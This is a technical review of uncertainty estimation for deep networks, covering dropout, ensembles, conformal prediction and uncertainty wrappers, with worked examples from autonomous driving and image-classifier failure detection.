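Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q. In the common version, every weight has its own Gaussian, and training adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. This divergence is the average of ln(q / posterior) over weights drawn from q. Henne and colleagues warn of a high bias, because the designer chooses the form of q by hand. The result is often too narrow. The divergence heavily penalises q for covering implausible weights but hardly at all for leaving out plausible ones. Separate Gaussians also can't represent weights that vary together. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.9, and an output depends on their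 sum, the best fit makes the output distribution less than a third as wide as it should be.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on after training, so each pass in operation runs a different thinned version of the network. Henne and colleagues describe this both as an ensemble with shared weights and as a form of variational inference. The method is easy to add to an existing design, but the width of the output distribution depends on the dropout rate, which the designer sets. Suppose four units each contribute 1 to a score of 4, and dropout scales up the surviving contributions to keep the average score at 4. The standard deviation of the score is then 1 at a dropout rate of 20% and 2 at 50%, even with the same weights and training data.

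A developer builds an ensemble by training the same network design several times from different random starting weights. The networks can run in parallel on separate hardware, but each needs its own training and storage. They are only loosely a sample from the posterior, because nothing makes training runs end at different weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, object that an ensemble trained on one dataset reflects randomness in the training procedure but not in which examples ended up in the dataset. Bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, captures some of this second kind of randomness, but each network then trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

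The Laplace approximation starts from a single network trained in the usual way, whose weights θ̂ lie near a minimum of the training loss, including the penalty that corresponds to the prior. It fits a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂, which describes its curvature. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. A monitor can estimate the output width by running the network with T sets of weights drawn from this Gaussian, or it can treat the network as linear in its weights near θ̂ and calculate the width from one pass and its gradients. The Gaussian covers only the region around one minimum, although very different weights may fit the data equally well. For a network with four million weights, H has 16 trillion entries, so practical versions keep only part of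 it, such as the entries for the last layer.

In test-time augmentation, the monitor crops, brightens or mirrors the image in several ways and measures how far the outputs spread, without changing the weights. The spread shows how sensitive one network is to changes that shouldn't matter, but it does not approximate the posterior. A network that has firmly learned a wrong rule may give the same wrong answer for every copy. The alterations must also preserve the correct answer. Mirroring, for example, turns a sign for a left bend into one for a right bend and moves the heart in a chest X-ray to the other side of the body.

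### Width from a single pass

Several methods avoid repeated passes. One is variance propagation, described by Henne and colleagues, which treats the random effect of dropout as a measurement error and calculates how it grows from layer to layer. In the example with four units and a dropout rate of 20%, each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the rule for independent errors gives a total standard deviation of √(4 × 0.25) = 1 without sampling. The result still depends on the dropout rate. According to Henne and colleagues, the results are comparable to those of Monte Carlo dropout.

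Another approach trains the network to output its own width. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, observe that most methods with a direct output of this kind capture noise in the data, whereas dropout and ensembles typically approximate the uncertainty about the weights. Evidential deep learning tries to capture the lack of data as well. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K categories. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, give the formulas

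S = Σ_k (e_k + 1), p_k = (e_k + 1) / S, u = K / S,

where p_k is the probability of category k and u, the vacuity, measures missing evidence. With two categories, evidence of 6 and 2 gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 with u = 0.20. Evidence of 69 and 29 gives the same probabilities with u = 0.02, much like the 10 and 1,000 roadside shapes. The difficulty lies in training, because a label gives the right category but not the right amount of evidence. Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses in which the strength of regularisation largely determined the amount, so that the resulting widths are meaningful only relative to one another.

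The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) bases the width of its output distribution on an input's distance from the training data. An ordinary network may map an unfamiliar input to almost the same internal values as a familiar one, so later layers cannot separate the two. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps preserve distances between inputs in suitable designs. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose output distribution widens as an input moves away from the training examples.

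Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods of estimating uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the target values from known distributions of functions, with known noise, so they could calculate how uncertain a predictor should be at every input. The rank correlation between estimated and true model uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A version of SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes did best, and evidential learning was one of the two worst, behind dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation. Adding spectral normalisation raised the correlation by about 0.1 for four methods that estimate the width from a single network, but did not improve it for ensembles or dropout. All the tests involved predicting a number from a table of measurements,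 so the ranking may differ for image classifiers.

### Measures of width and the split into two parts

Once a monitor has T probabilities p_1, …, p_T for a category, with mean p̄, it can calculate their variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a formula that relates this variance to the total uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the category:

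p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t) + (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − p̄)²

The left side is the variance of a label that equals 1 with probability p̄ and 0 otherwise. The first term on the right is data uncertainty, the average variance that would remain if one of the sampled networks were exactly right. The second term is model uncertainty, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ.

Suppose five sampled networks give probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.21, and another five all give 0.70. Both sets have a mean of 0.70, so both have a total variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. In the first set, model uncertainty (the average squared deviation from the mean) is 0.108 and data uncertainty (the average of p(1 − p)) is 0.102, so they contribute about equally. In the second set the networks agree, so the whole 0.21 is data uncertainty.

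A split based on entropy is more common. The entropy of a list of probabilities, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, is zero when one category has a probability of 1 and highest when all categories are equally likely. The entropy of the networks' averaged output is the total uncertainty, and the average of the networks' separate entropies is the data part. The difference is the mutual information, which is used as the model part. It measures how much knowing which network is right would reduce the uncertainty about the category.

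| Invented example | 0.99, 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.21 | Five times 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Data part | 0.102 | 0.210 |
| Model part | 0.108 | 0 |
| Total entropy | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Data part (average entropy) | 0.328 | 0.611 |
| Model part (mutual information) | 0.283 | 0 |

The total is the same in both columns because it depends only on the averaged output. An alarm based on total variance or total entropy is therefore just a confidence threshold on that average. An alarm on the model part adds information about disagreement between the networks. For example, a limit of 0.05 on the variance between networks would reject the first output and accept the second. The variance and entropy splits differ in both scale and balance, with the model part making up 51% of the total for variance and 46% for entropy.

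Five samples are also too few for a precise estimate. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five, the usual correction for a small sample, raises the variance between networks from 0.108 to 0.135. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further restriction, which matters most for confident outputs. If five networks average 0.98 for one of two categories, their disagreement is greatest when four give 1.00 and the fifth gives 0.90. The total entropy is then 0.098, but the mutual information is only 0.033, so at least 66% of the total must count as data uncertainty. Fifty networks could reach the same average with 49 outputs of 1 and one of 0, and then the entire 0.098 would be model uncertainty.

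Christensen and colleagues think this limit partly explains why measured model uncertainty shrinks as networks grow. In their experiments on small images, with networks of 4 to 41 million weights, larger networks were more accurate and more confident, and model uncertainty's share of total entropy fell to about 20%. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the share again. A builder who changes the network size or the number of samples should therefore reset the alarm threshold.

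### When the method makes the output narrow

A prior can narrow the output distribution without additional data. With 7 pedestrians among 10 similar shapes, and every share equally plausible beforehand, the standard deviation was 0.13. If the designer instead chooses a prior equivalent to having already seen 49 pedestrians and 49 other objects, the estimate becomes 0.52 and its standard deviation 0.05. The distribution is then little more than a third as wide, but the estimate has moved away from the observed share of 0.7. In a network, the prior usually takes the form of a penalty on large weights.

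Ensembles have no explicit prior, but their starting weights can act like one. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Training then never changes w₂, so each ensemble member keeps its random starting value. For a new input with x₂ = 1, those values spread the outputs. A starting standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the spread, and a standard deviation of 1 adds 1. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives a general formula for this effect in models that fit their training data exactly. Young also proves that the opposite failure occurs in models that learn one shared rule from many datasets. The ensemble members converge on the same ideal average prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero while real uncertainty remains. In one of Young's experiments, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude although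 the true uncertainty did not change.

Networks can also agree because they make the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, and they all missed the curve in much the same way, so the ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty was low exactly where its predictions were poor. Its noise estimate was too high there, because a network that estimates noise from its own errors also counts its failure to fit the curve as noise. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every network misses the true value by 0.5, the estimated variance is about 0.26.

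In every method that Wizgall and colleagues tested, the estimates tracked the spread of functions that the data allowed more closely than they tracked the expected error, which also includes the predictor's own bias. A builder can detect some of the width's dependence on the settings by repeating the estimate with another dropout rate, prior or starting scale. If the width changes a lot on the same training data, it reflects the settings as much as the evidence. This test will not detect a bias that all versions share.

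### Is the split well defined?

Researchers call data uncertainty "aleatoric" and model uncertainty "epistemic". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to this distinction. By the usual definition, more data would reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. Critics accept the intuition but dispute whether any formula expresses it.

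Researchers disagree about what model uncertainty measures. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, consider a learner that has ruled out every possibility except a probability of 0 and a probability of 1. Its model uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that still fit. Mutual information measures disagreement, so it is 0.693 here but only 0.193 when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. *An Isotropic Approach* cites this as a fault, arguing that total ignorance should score highest, and prefers to split uncertainty by variance. But variance ranks the two cases in the same order, at 0.25 and 0.083, so switching to it does not settle the disagreement.

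Young criticises the definition itself. To illustrate the argument, suppose that all training images come from one country, and that a sign used only in the next country means either "stop" or "give way", with equal probability as far as anyone knows. However many domestic images the developers add, the mutual information for the foreign sign stays at its maximum, so by that measure all the uncertainty counts as model uncertainty. But because more data from the same source never reduces it, the usual definition says it should count as data uncertainty. One labelled image from abroad would remove it. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition, and proposes a third category for uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce. *JUCAL* (2026) otherwise keeps the conventional distinction, but points out that developers can reduce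 data uncertainty too, by measuring additional features. For example, a second camera might clearly show a sign that is blurred in the first camera's image.

Kirchhof and colleagues report tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two uncertainty estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods. Estimates that correlate this strongly can hardly identify two different problems. Wizgall and colleagues reply that some of the correlation is real, since the true values in their own tests had an average correlation of 0.42. Compared with the true values, ensembles showed no excess correlation and dropout showed little, but evidential learning and some other methods still produced estimates that were too strongly correlated. These results depend on defining model uncertainty as the spread of plausible functions. When Wizgall and colleagues also included the predictor's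 bias, the excess correlation was larger for nearly every method.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes the confusion to the use of two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for noise in the data, a model's beliefs, its accuracy and the value of collecting more examples. It describes mutual information as only an estimate, and potentially a very inaccurate one, of how far unlimited new data would reduce the uncertainty. The paper proposes starting from the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. A squared penalty for errors then leads to variance as the measure of uncertainty, and a logarithmic penalty leads to entropy.

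In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) use the same idea to defend the existing measures. They show that each common split follows mathematically from a choice of penalty, so variance and entropy give different answers because they assume different penalties, and neither is wrong. They also reject the complaint by Jiménez and colleagues that model uncertainty leaves out bias. They argue that bias is the gap between the model and reality, which no one can calculate without knowing the truth, so it was never part of the model's uncertainty. On either view, a runtime monitor cannot observe bias, so the error can be large even when the estimated model uncertainty is small.

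The split of uncertainty into a data part and a model part remains in wide use. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for such methods, presents the entropy version as standard practice and also covers its known faults and several alternatives. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates the two parts by separate mechanisms and reports that only the model part was informative about errors. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026) recommend choosing the measure by its purpose, and find mutual information best for detecting unfamiliar inputs but not for every other task. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, propose adding uncertainty about the domain as a third part. For a monitor, the formula matters more than the name of the measure, so a builder should record which formula produced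 the score and test that score on labelled errors, as with any other check.

### Heatmaps with their own uncertainty

Sampling also shows how stable a heatmap is. Jeong and colleagues describe work by Chakraborty and colleagues, who computed heatmaps across ensembles of Bayesian networks and then mapped the mean and variance for each part of the image. In an invented example, one cell has a value of 4 in all five maps, and another has values of 10, 8, 2, 0 and 0. Both average 4, but the standard deviations are 0 and 4.2, so the second cell's importance depends heavily on which network produced the map. Computing time rises with the number of maps. At the 0.0265 seconds that Nishankar and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM, five maps take 0.13 seconds, during which a camera takes four images. A stable map can still be misleading, because all five networks may have learned the same mistake.

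Jeong and colleagues map the uncertainty about the decision, using evidential learning to separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence. With two categories, the probabilities are both 0.50 whether each category has evidence of 0 or 9, but the vacuity, which measures missing evidence, is 1 when each has 0 and 0.10 when each has 9. Their method computes a heatmap for each category and combines these into one map of where evidence is missing and another of where the categories compete. Such maps could help a developer decide whether an image is unfamiliar or ambiguous, but they depend on how much evidence the network assigns, which regularisation can strongly influence.

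## How reliable output width is and what error bounds can be proved

A wide output is a useful warning only if wrong decisions tend to have wider outputs than correct ones. Results from simulated driving suggest that they do. In image classification, where researchers could compare width with the network's own confidence, width has rarely been better at identifying errors. Statistical methods can turn any such score into a bound on errors, provided that future inputs resemble the labelled cases used to calculate the bound.

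### Ensembles in the driving simulator

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on the simulated laps from the ThirdEye study. The network outputs a steering angle, so the width is the variance of the angles across several networks or dropout passes. As in the ThirdEye study, the monitor scored each one-second stretch by its highest value and had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. The team counted 265 failures in the laps. The table averages the results over the three lead times and the three kinds of lap (very different weather or light, milder bad weather, and faulty networks in sunshine).

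| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 0.90 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 0.76 |
| SelfOracle (camera image) | 79% | 60% | 0.75 |
| ThirdEye (heatmap) | 88% | 24% | 0.66 |

The ensembles achieved this with a threshold that only 0.1% of normal stretches should exceed, compared with 5% for ThirdEye. On a sunny road, that means about one false alarm every 17 minutes instead of three a minute. Five networks running in parallel on a desktop processor took 2.5 milliseconds per image, 50 networks took 17.7, and 32 dropout passes took 13.6. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles. Raising the number of dropout passes to 128 did not improve detection.

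In very different weather or light, the five-network ensemble caught every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct, so the abstract's statement that ensembles worked "without any false alarms" does not hold for this ensemble. In milder bad weather, it caught 100% of failures one second before they happened but 70% three seconds before.

Grewal and colleagues tried five alarm thresholds and reported each method at its best one, which overstates how well they all perform. They also replaced ThirdEye's fixed windows of 15 images with windows that match each recording's frame rate. SelfOracle beat ThirdEye by 0.75 to 0.66 in their study but lost by 0.57 to 0.85 in the ThirdEye paper, so the ranking can reverse when the evaluation changes and is weak evidence about which monitor is better.

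The team also had to train new networks for the ensembles, and kept only those that drove well. On the laps with a faulty network, the ensemble therefore seems to have measured how unusual the camera's view had become as the car drifted, rather than how uncertain the faulty network was. Such a monitor may still be useful as a second opinion. Because the networks output a steering angle rather than a choice between categories, the study had no margin between categories to compare the width with.

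### Width against plain confidence

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, made that comparison for image classifiers. They used six image collections, including camera-trap photos of animals (iWildCam), tissue samples (CAMELYON) and house numbers (SVHN). Some tests used ordinary images, and others used corrupted images or new subclasses, such as kinds of ape missing from the training data.

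The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for their convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better. "Confidence" is the highest softmax probability, which ranks decisions exactly as the margin does when there are two categories. Mutual information measures the disagreement among 50 dropout passes.

| Test images | Confidence, one pass | Confidence, average of 50 passes | Mutual information, 50 passes |
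|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| iWildCam, new subclasses | 69.5 | 65.9 | 71.0 |
| BREEDS, ordinary | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 175 | 173 | 176 |
| CAMELYON, ordinary | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
| CAMELYON, new subclasses | 143 | 151 | 164 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 230 | 217 | 221 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 282 |
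| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 |

Mutual information did better than one-pass confidence in five of the twelve tests and tied in one. It did worse than the averaged confidence in all twelve, although both scores come from the same 50 passes. Dropout therefore helped by averaging the outputs, which also makes the classifier more accurate, rather than by measuring their spread. Each decision needs 50 passes, which at 30 images a second leaves 0.7 milliseconds per pass if they run in sequence.

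With vision transformers, mutual information did better than one-pass confidence on five of the six ordinary test sets but worse on all six shifted ones. It fell furthest behind on new subclasses of CAMELYON, scoring 316 against 62.5 for one-pass confidence (lower is better). Averaged confidence did almost as badly there, at 304, so the dropout network itself probably made more errors.

Jaeger and colleagues also looked for a practical difference between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. In theory, average entropy should work best on ordinary images and mutual information on unfamiliar ones. Average entropy did generally do better on ordinary images, but mutual information did not generally do better on unfamiliar ones.

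Rounding can make confidence look worse at detecting failures than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1, so many confident decisions tie. Switching to 64 bits raised the failure-detection AUROC of a transformer's confidence on CIFAR-10 from 0.859 to 0.949. A monitor that uses the difference between the two highest scores, without applying softmax, also avoids the ties.

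None of the methods in the benchmark beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still describes it as the best confidence score across many datasets and network designs. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared it with 19 other scores that require no retraining, using five classifiers and 77 sets of shifted images for each (385 comparisons).

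Their own score, CANARY, combines confidence with the distance between the network's internal values for an image and those for correctly classified training images of the predicted category. The distance leaves out the directions in which the values vary most. CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the strongest of three classifiers reported in detail and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest. The extra computation took about 50 microseconds per image.

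Shin and Kim also found that distances add little to confidence because confidence already contains most of the same information. Comparing an image with its predicted category, instead of with the whole training set, raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points, but that of distance and confidence combined by only about 0.2 points.

Neither benchmark tested ensembles, so they can't confirm or refute the good results ensembles had in the driving simulator. Jaeger and colleagues also used width only as a replacement for confidence. A builder who already has the margin needs to know what width adds to it, which requires a model that includes both scores.

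### Confident errors on familiar inputs

Output width can't reveal an error that every credible network makes. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 roadside shapes that look alike to the network, of which 970 are pedestrians and 30 are posts (invented figures). Every well-trained network will give such a shape a probability of about 0.97 of being a pedestrian. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.005, so the output is narrow for all these shapes, including the 3% that are posts.

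Mislabelled data have a worse effect. If annotators consistently labelled people on electric scooters as pedestrians, every network in an ensemble would learn to do the same, and more data from those annotators would narrow the output further around the wrong answer. Shin and Kim acknowledge a similar limit to their distance score, which misses an error when the image is typical of the wrong category.

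### Narrow outputs far from the training data

Willers and colleagues' warning about rectified linear units rests on a short argument. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Take an input x and move outwards along the straight line through it, to δx for larger and larger δ. The line can cross only finitely many boundaries, so beyond some distance it stays in one region. The score of each category k there has the form

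z_k = a_k δ + b_k.

If one category has the largest slope a_k, its lead over every other category grows in proportion to δ, and its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, suppose there are two categories and the lead grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Ignoring b_k, the lead is 2 after 4 units, which gives a probability of 0.88, and 10 after 20 units, which gives 0.99995. The training data influence the slopes, but nothing makes the lead shrink where there are no data.

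The argument shows that the design itself does nothing to prevent confident answers on strange images. Some strange images can still get an unconfident answer, because pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't lie arbitrarily far out, and because two categories can share the largest slope.

Averaging over many plausible networks partly corrects overconfidence far from the data. Suppose that, at a large distance δ from the data, the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the score for "post" by wδ, and that w has a Gaussian posterior with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures). As δ grows, almost every sampled network assigns a probability near 1 to "pedestrian" if w is positive, or to "post" if w is negative. The averaged probability of "pedestrian" therefore approaches the share of networks with a positive w, which is 97.7%. This is below 1 but still far too high for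 an input unlike anything in the training data.

A small ensemble may not show the disagreement. If a monitor draws five networks from this distribution, there is an 89% chance that all five agree, and the output width is then close to zero.

The probability falls back to 50% only if the uncertainty about the lead grows faster than the lead itself. A Gaussian distribution over the weights of one linear region makes both grow at the same rate. By contrast, the predicted scores of SNGP's Gaussian-process output layer return to a default value far from the training examples, while their variance stays large. This works only if the earlier layers keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones, which spectral normalisation does not ensure for every input.

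### Conformal prediction

The methods so far produce scores without guarantees. Training another model to predict the network's errors doesn't solve this, because, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out, nothing guarantees that model either. Conformal prediction obtains a guarantee by comparing each new case with labelled ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. It returns a set of categories that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, known as the coverage. With 999 labelled cases and a 5% target for errors, it works as follows:

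1. Set aside the 999 cases, which the network must not have trained on. They form the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the network's output fits the true label badly. One option is 1 minus the probability of the true category.
3. Sort the scores. In general, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the target. Here the rank is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
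4. For a new input, calculate the score that each category would have if it were the true one. The prediction set contains every category whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.90, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 0.10. For the earlier probabilities of 0.867 for "pedestrian", 0.117 for "cyclist" and 0.016 for "post", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist". With a threshold of 0.80, it would contain only "pedestrian".

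The proof uses only the rank of the new case's score, so it holds even if the network or the score is poor. The new case, with its unknown true label, and the 999 others make 1,000 cases. If these are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The true category is in the set if this score does not exceed the threshold, which happens when its rank is 950 or lower. The probability of that is 95% (ignoring ties).

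A poor score instead leads to large sets. If the score were random noise, each category would have a 95% chance of being in the set. With three categories, the average set would contain 2.85 of them, and fewer than one set in 100 would contain exactly one. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the set does not contain exactly one category would then do so for almost every input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

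Output width can be part of the score. For a network that predicts a number, Angelopoulos and Bates divide the size of each calibration error by the estimated width for that input, which may come from an ensemble or from dropout. In an invented example where the 950th smallest ratio is 2.2, a steering angle of 3° with a width of 0.5° gets an interval of 3° ± 1.1°, and the same angle with a width of 2° gets 3° ± 4.4°. If every width were half as large as it should be, the ratios would double and the intervals would stay the same. Calibration therefore corrects the overall scale of the widths, but not widths that are large for easy inputs and small for hard ones.

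The same ranking can limit false alarms without examples of failures. If a builder collects 999 scores from normal operation and sets the alarm threshold at the 950th smallest, a new normal input exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%. Stricter limits need more data, with at least 999 exchangeable stretches of normal driving for 0.1% and 99,999 for 0.001%. Grewal and colleagues set thresholds this strict with less data by fitting a gamma distribution to the scores, so their false-alarm rates depend on how well that distribution fits the extreme tail.

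### Bounding errors among accepted decisions

Prediction sets with 95% coverage do not guarantee 95% accuracy for a monitor that accepts a decision when the set contains one category. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain a single category, and all 50 sets without the true label are among those 600. Then 8.3% of the accepted decisions are wrong, although the coverage is exactly 95%.

Selective classification, in which a system accepts some decisions and rejects others, needs its own error bound. The builder chooses an alarm threshold on one labelled sample and applies it to a second. In the earlier invented example, a monitor accepted 800 of 1,000 decisions, and 40 of those were wrong. If the true error rate among accepted decisions were 6.5%, a sample of 800 would contain 40 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 6.5%. Proving a limit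 of 5% with the same confidence would require no more than 29 errors among the 800 accepted decisions.

Trying many thresholds on the second sample and keeping the best one would invalidate the bound, since one of them may look good by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of being wrong among the thresholds, for instance 0.5% for each of ten. Alternatively, one can fix the order in advance, starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it until the bound first fails. Each test may then use the full 5%, because testing stops at the first failure. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend Learn then Test, a general framework for such problems, when the error measure does not steadily improve as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among accepted decisions is such a measure, because a stricter threshold may remove more correct decisions than wrong ones.

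The share of *all* decisions that are both accepted and wrong falls steadily as the threshold becomes stricter, so a builder can use a simpler method, conformal risk control. With 999 calibration cases, the builder can keep this share at or below 0.5% on average by choosing the loosest threshold at which at most 4 of the cases are accepted and wrong. The limit is 4 because the number of such cases plus one, divided by 1,000, must not exceed 0.005.

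These bounds also hold for any score, but a monitor with a poor score raises more alarms. If a network is wrong in 10% of cases and the monitor's score is random, about 10% of the accepted decisions are wrong at every threshold. No threshold can then bring the true error rate down to 5%, so a monitor with a 5% limit must reject everything.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper gives each decision an error bound that depends on the current conditions. It treats the network as a black box and measures conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about these conditions, sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates. The wrapper calculates an upper limit on the error rate in each group. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), the data for these limits must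 represent the intended use and be separate from the data used to build the tree. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) chooses wrappers over conformal prediction for a yes-or-no decision because the task requires an uncertainty for a single answer.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built an uncertainty wrapper for a network that recognises German traffic signs. They added artificial rain, haze, blur and other defects to the images, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. Each group had at least 200 calibration cases, and each upper limit on the error rate had a confidence of 99.9%. At that confidence, 200 cases with no errors would only support a limit of 3.4%, and a limit of 0.72% would require about 960 cases with no errors.

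The same sign appears in many consecutive images taken from a car, so the team also combined the answers by majority vote. This lowered the error rate from 7.89% for single images to 5.57%. The extended wrapper also used earlier answers, for instance how many agreed with the current majority. It gave 65.9% of the cases a limit of 0.72%, the lowest of any group. A wrapper that assessed each image separately gave its lowest limit to just over half as many cases, and that limit was more than twice as high.

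Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images would have given much lower but incorrect figures. Two images with an error probability of 10% each would give 1%, which assumes that the errors are independent, but the same fog may blur both images. In tests by Groß and colleagues, this method was highly overconfident because the errors within a series were strongly dependent.

Dependence between images may also affect the wrapper's own limits. The roughly 110,000 calibration images came from only 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways. If the calculation treated every image as an independent case, the limits are tighter than the evidence supports. The study also left out the wrapper component that checks whether the network is being used within its intended scope, such as on German roads, so the limits apply only when it is.

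### What a 95% guarantee leaves open

Conformal coverage is an average over cases. Coverage could be 99% for nine-tenths of the cases and 59% for the rest, and still average 95%, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. If the smaller group were images taken at night, the system would meet its guarantee but miss the correct answer in about two out of five night-time cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets always contain the correct answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee the coverage for every individual input.

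Builders can obtain a guarantee for known groups by calibrating each one separately. With a 5% target, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores and the set must contain every category. The monitor must also be able to recognise the group in operation, for example by measuring how dark an input is, so this method can't cover conditions that nobody anticipated. If the groups are defined by the true category, which the monitor doesn't know, the builder calculates a threshold for each category, and the monitor compares each candidate category's score with that category's threshold.

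Coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases and a 5% target error rate, one system's long-run coverage usually lies between about 93.6% and 96.3%. With 99 cases, it usually lies between about 90% and 98%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes. A thousand consecutive camera images from one drive would count as far fewer cases, because they are not exchangeable with images from other drives.

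### Weaker assumptions under shift

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested conformal prediction, with a target coverage of 90%, on tabular data that the COVID-19 pandemic had altered. Depending on the task, coverage was between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data from before the shift, and between 12% and 100% on the later data. Two standard tests detected a shift in every task, but they could not distinguish the tasks in which coverage collapsed from those in which it held.

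Probabilities lose their calibration in a similar way. A common correction divides all scores by one number, chosen so that decisions with a stated probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. If only 75% of such decisions are right at a new hospital, the stated probability is still 90% after the old correction. Ranking can remain good even when calibration is lost, as it did for edema at Stanford, so Jaeger and colleagues treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks. Restoring calibration normally requires labelled cases from the new site.

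Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a shift in the mix of inputs without new labels, if the relationship between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used on 5% infants and 95% adults. Each infant in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each adult a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Computing the threshold from the weighted scores restores the guarantee. However, the threshold is less stable, because 1,000 cases with these weights are equivalent to about 550 equally weighted ones.

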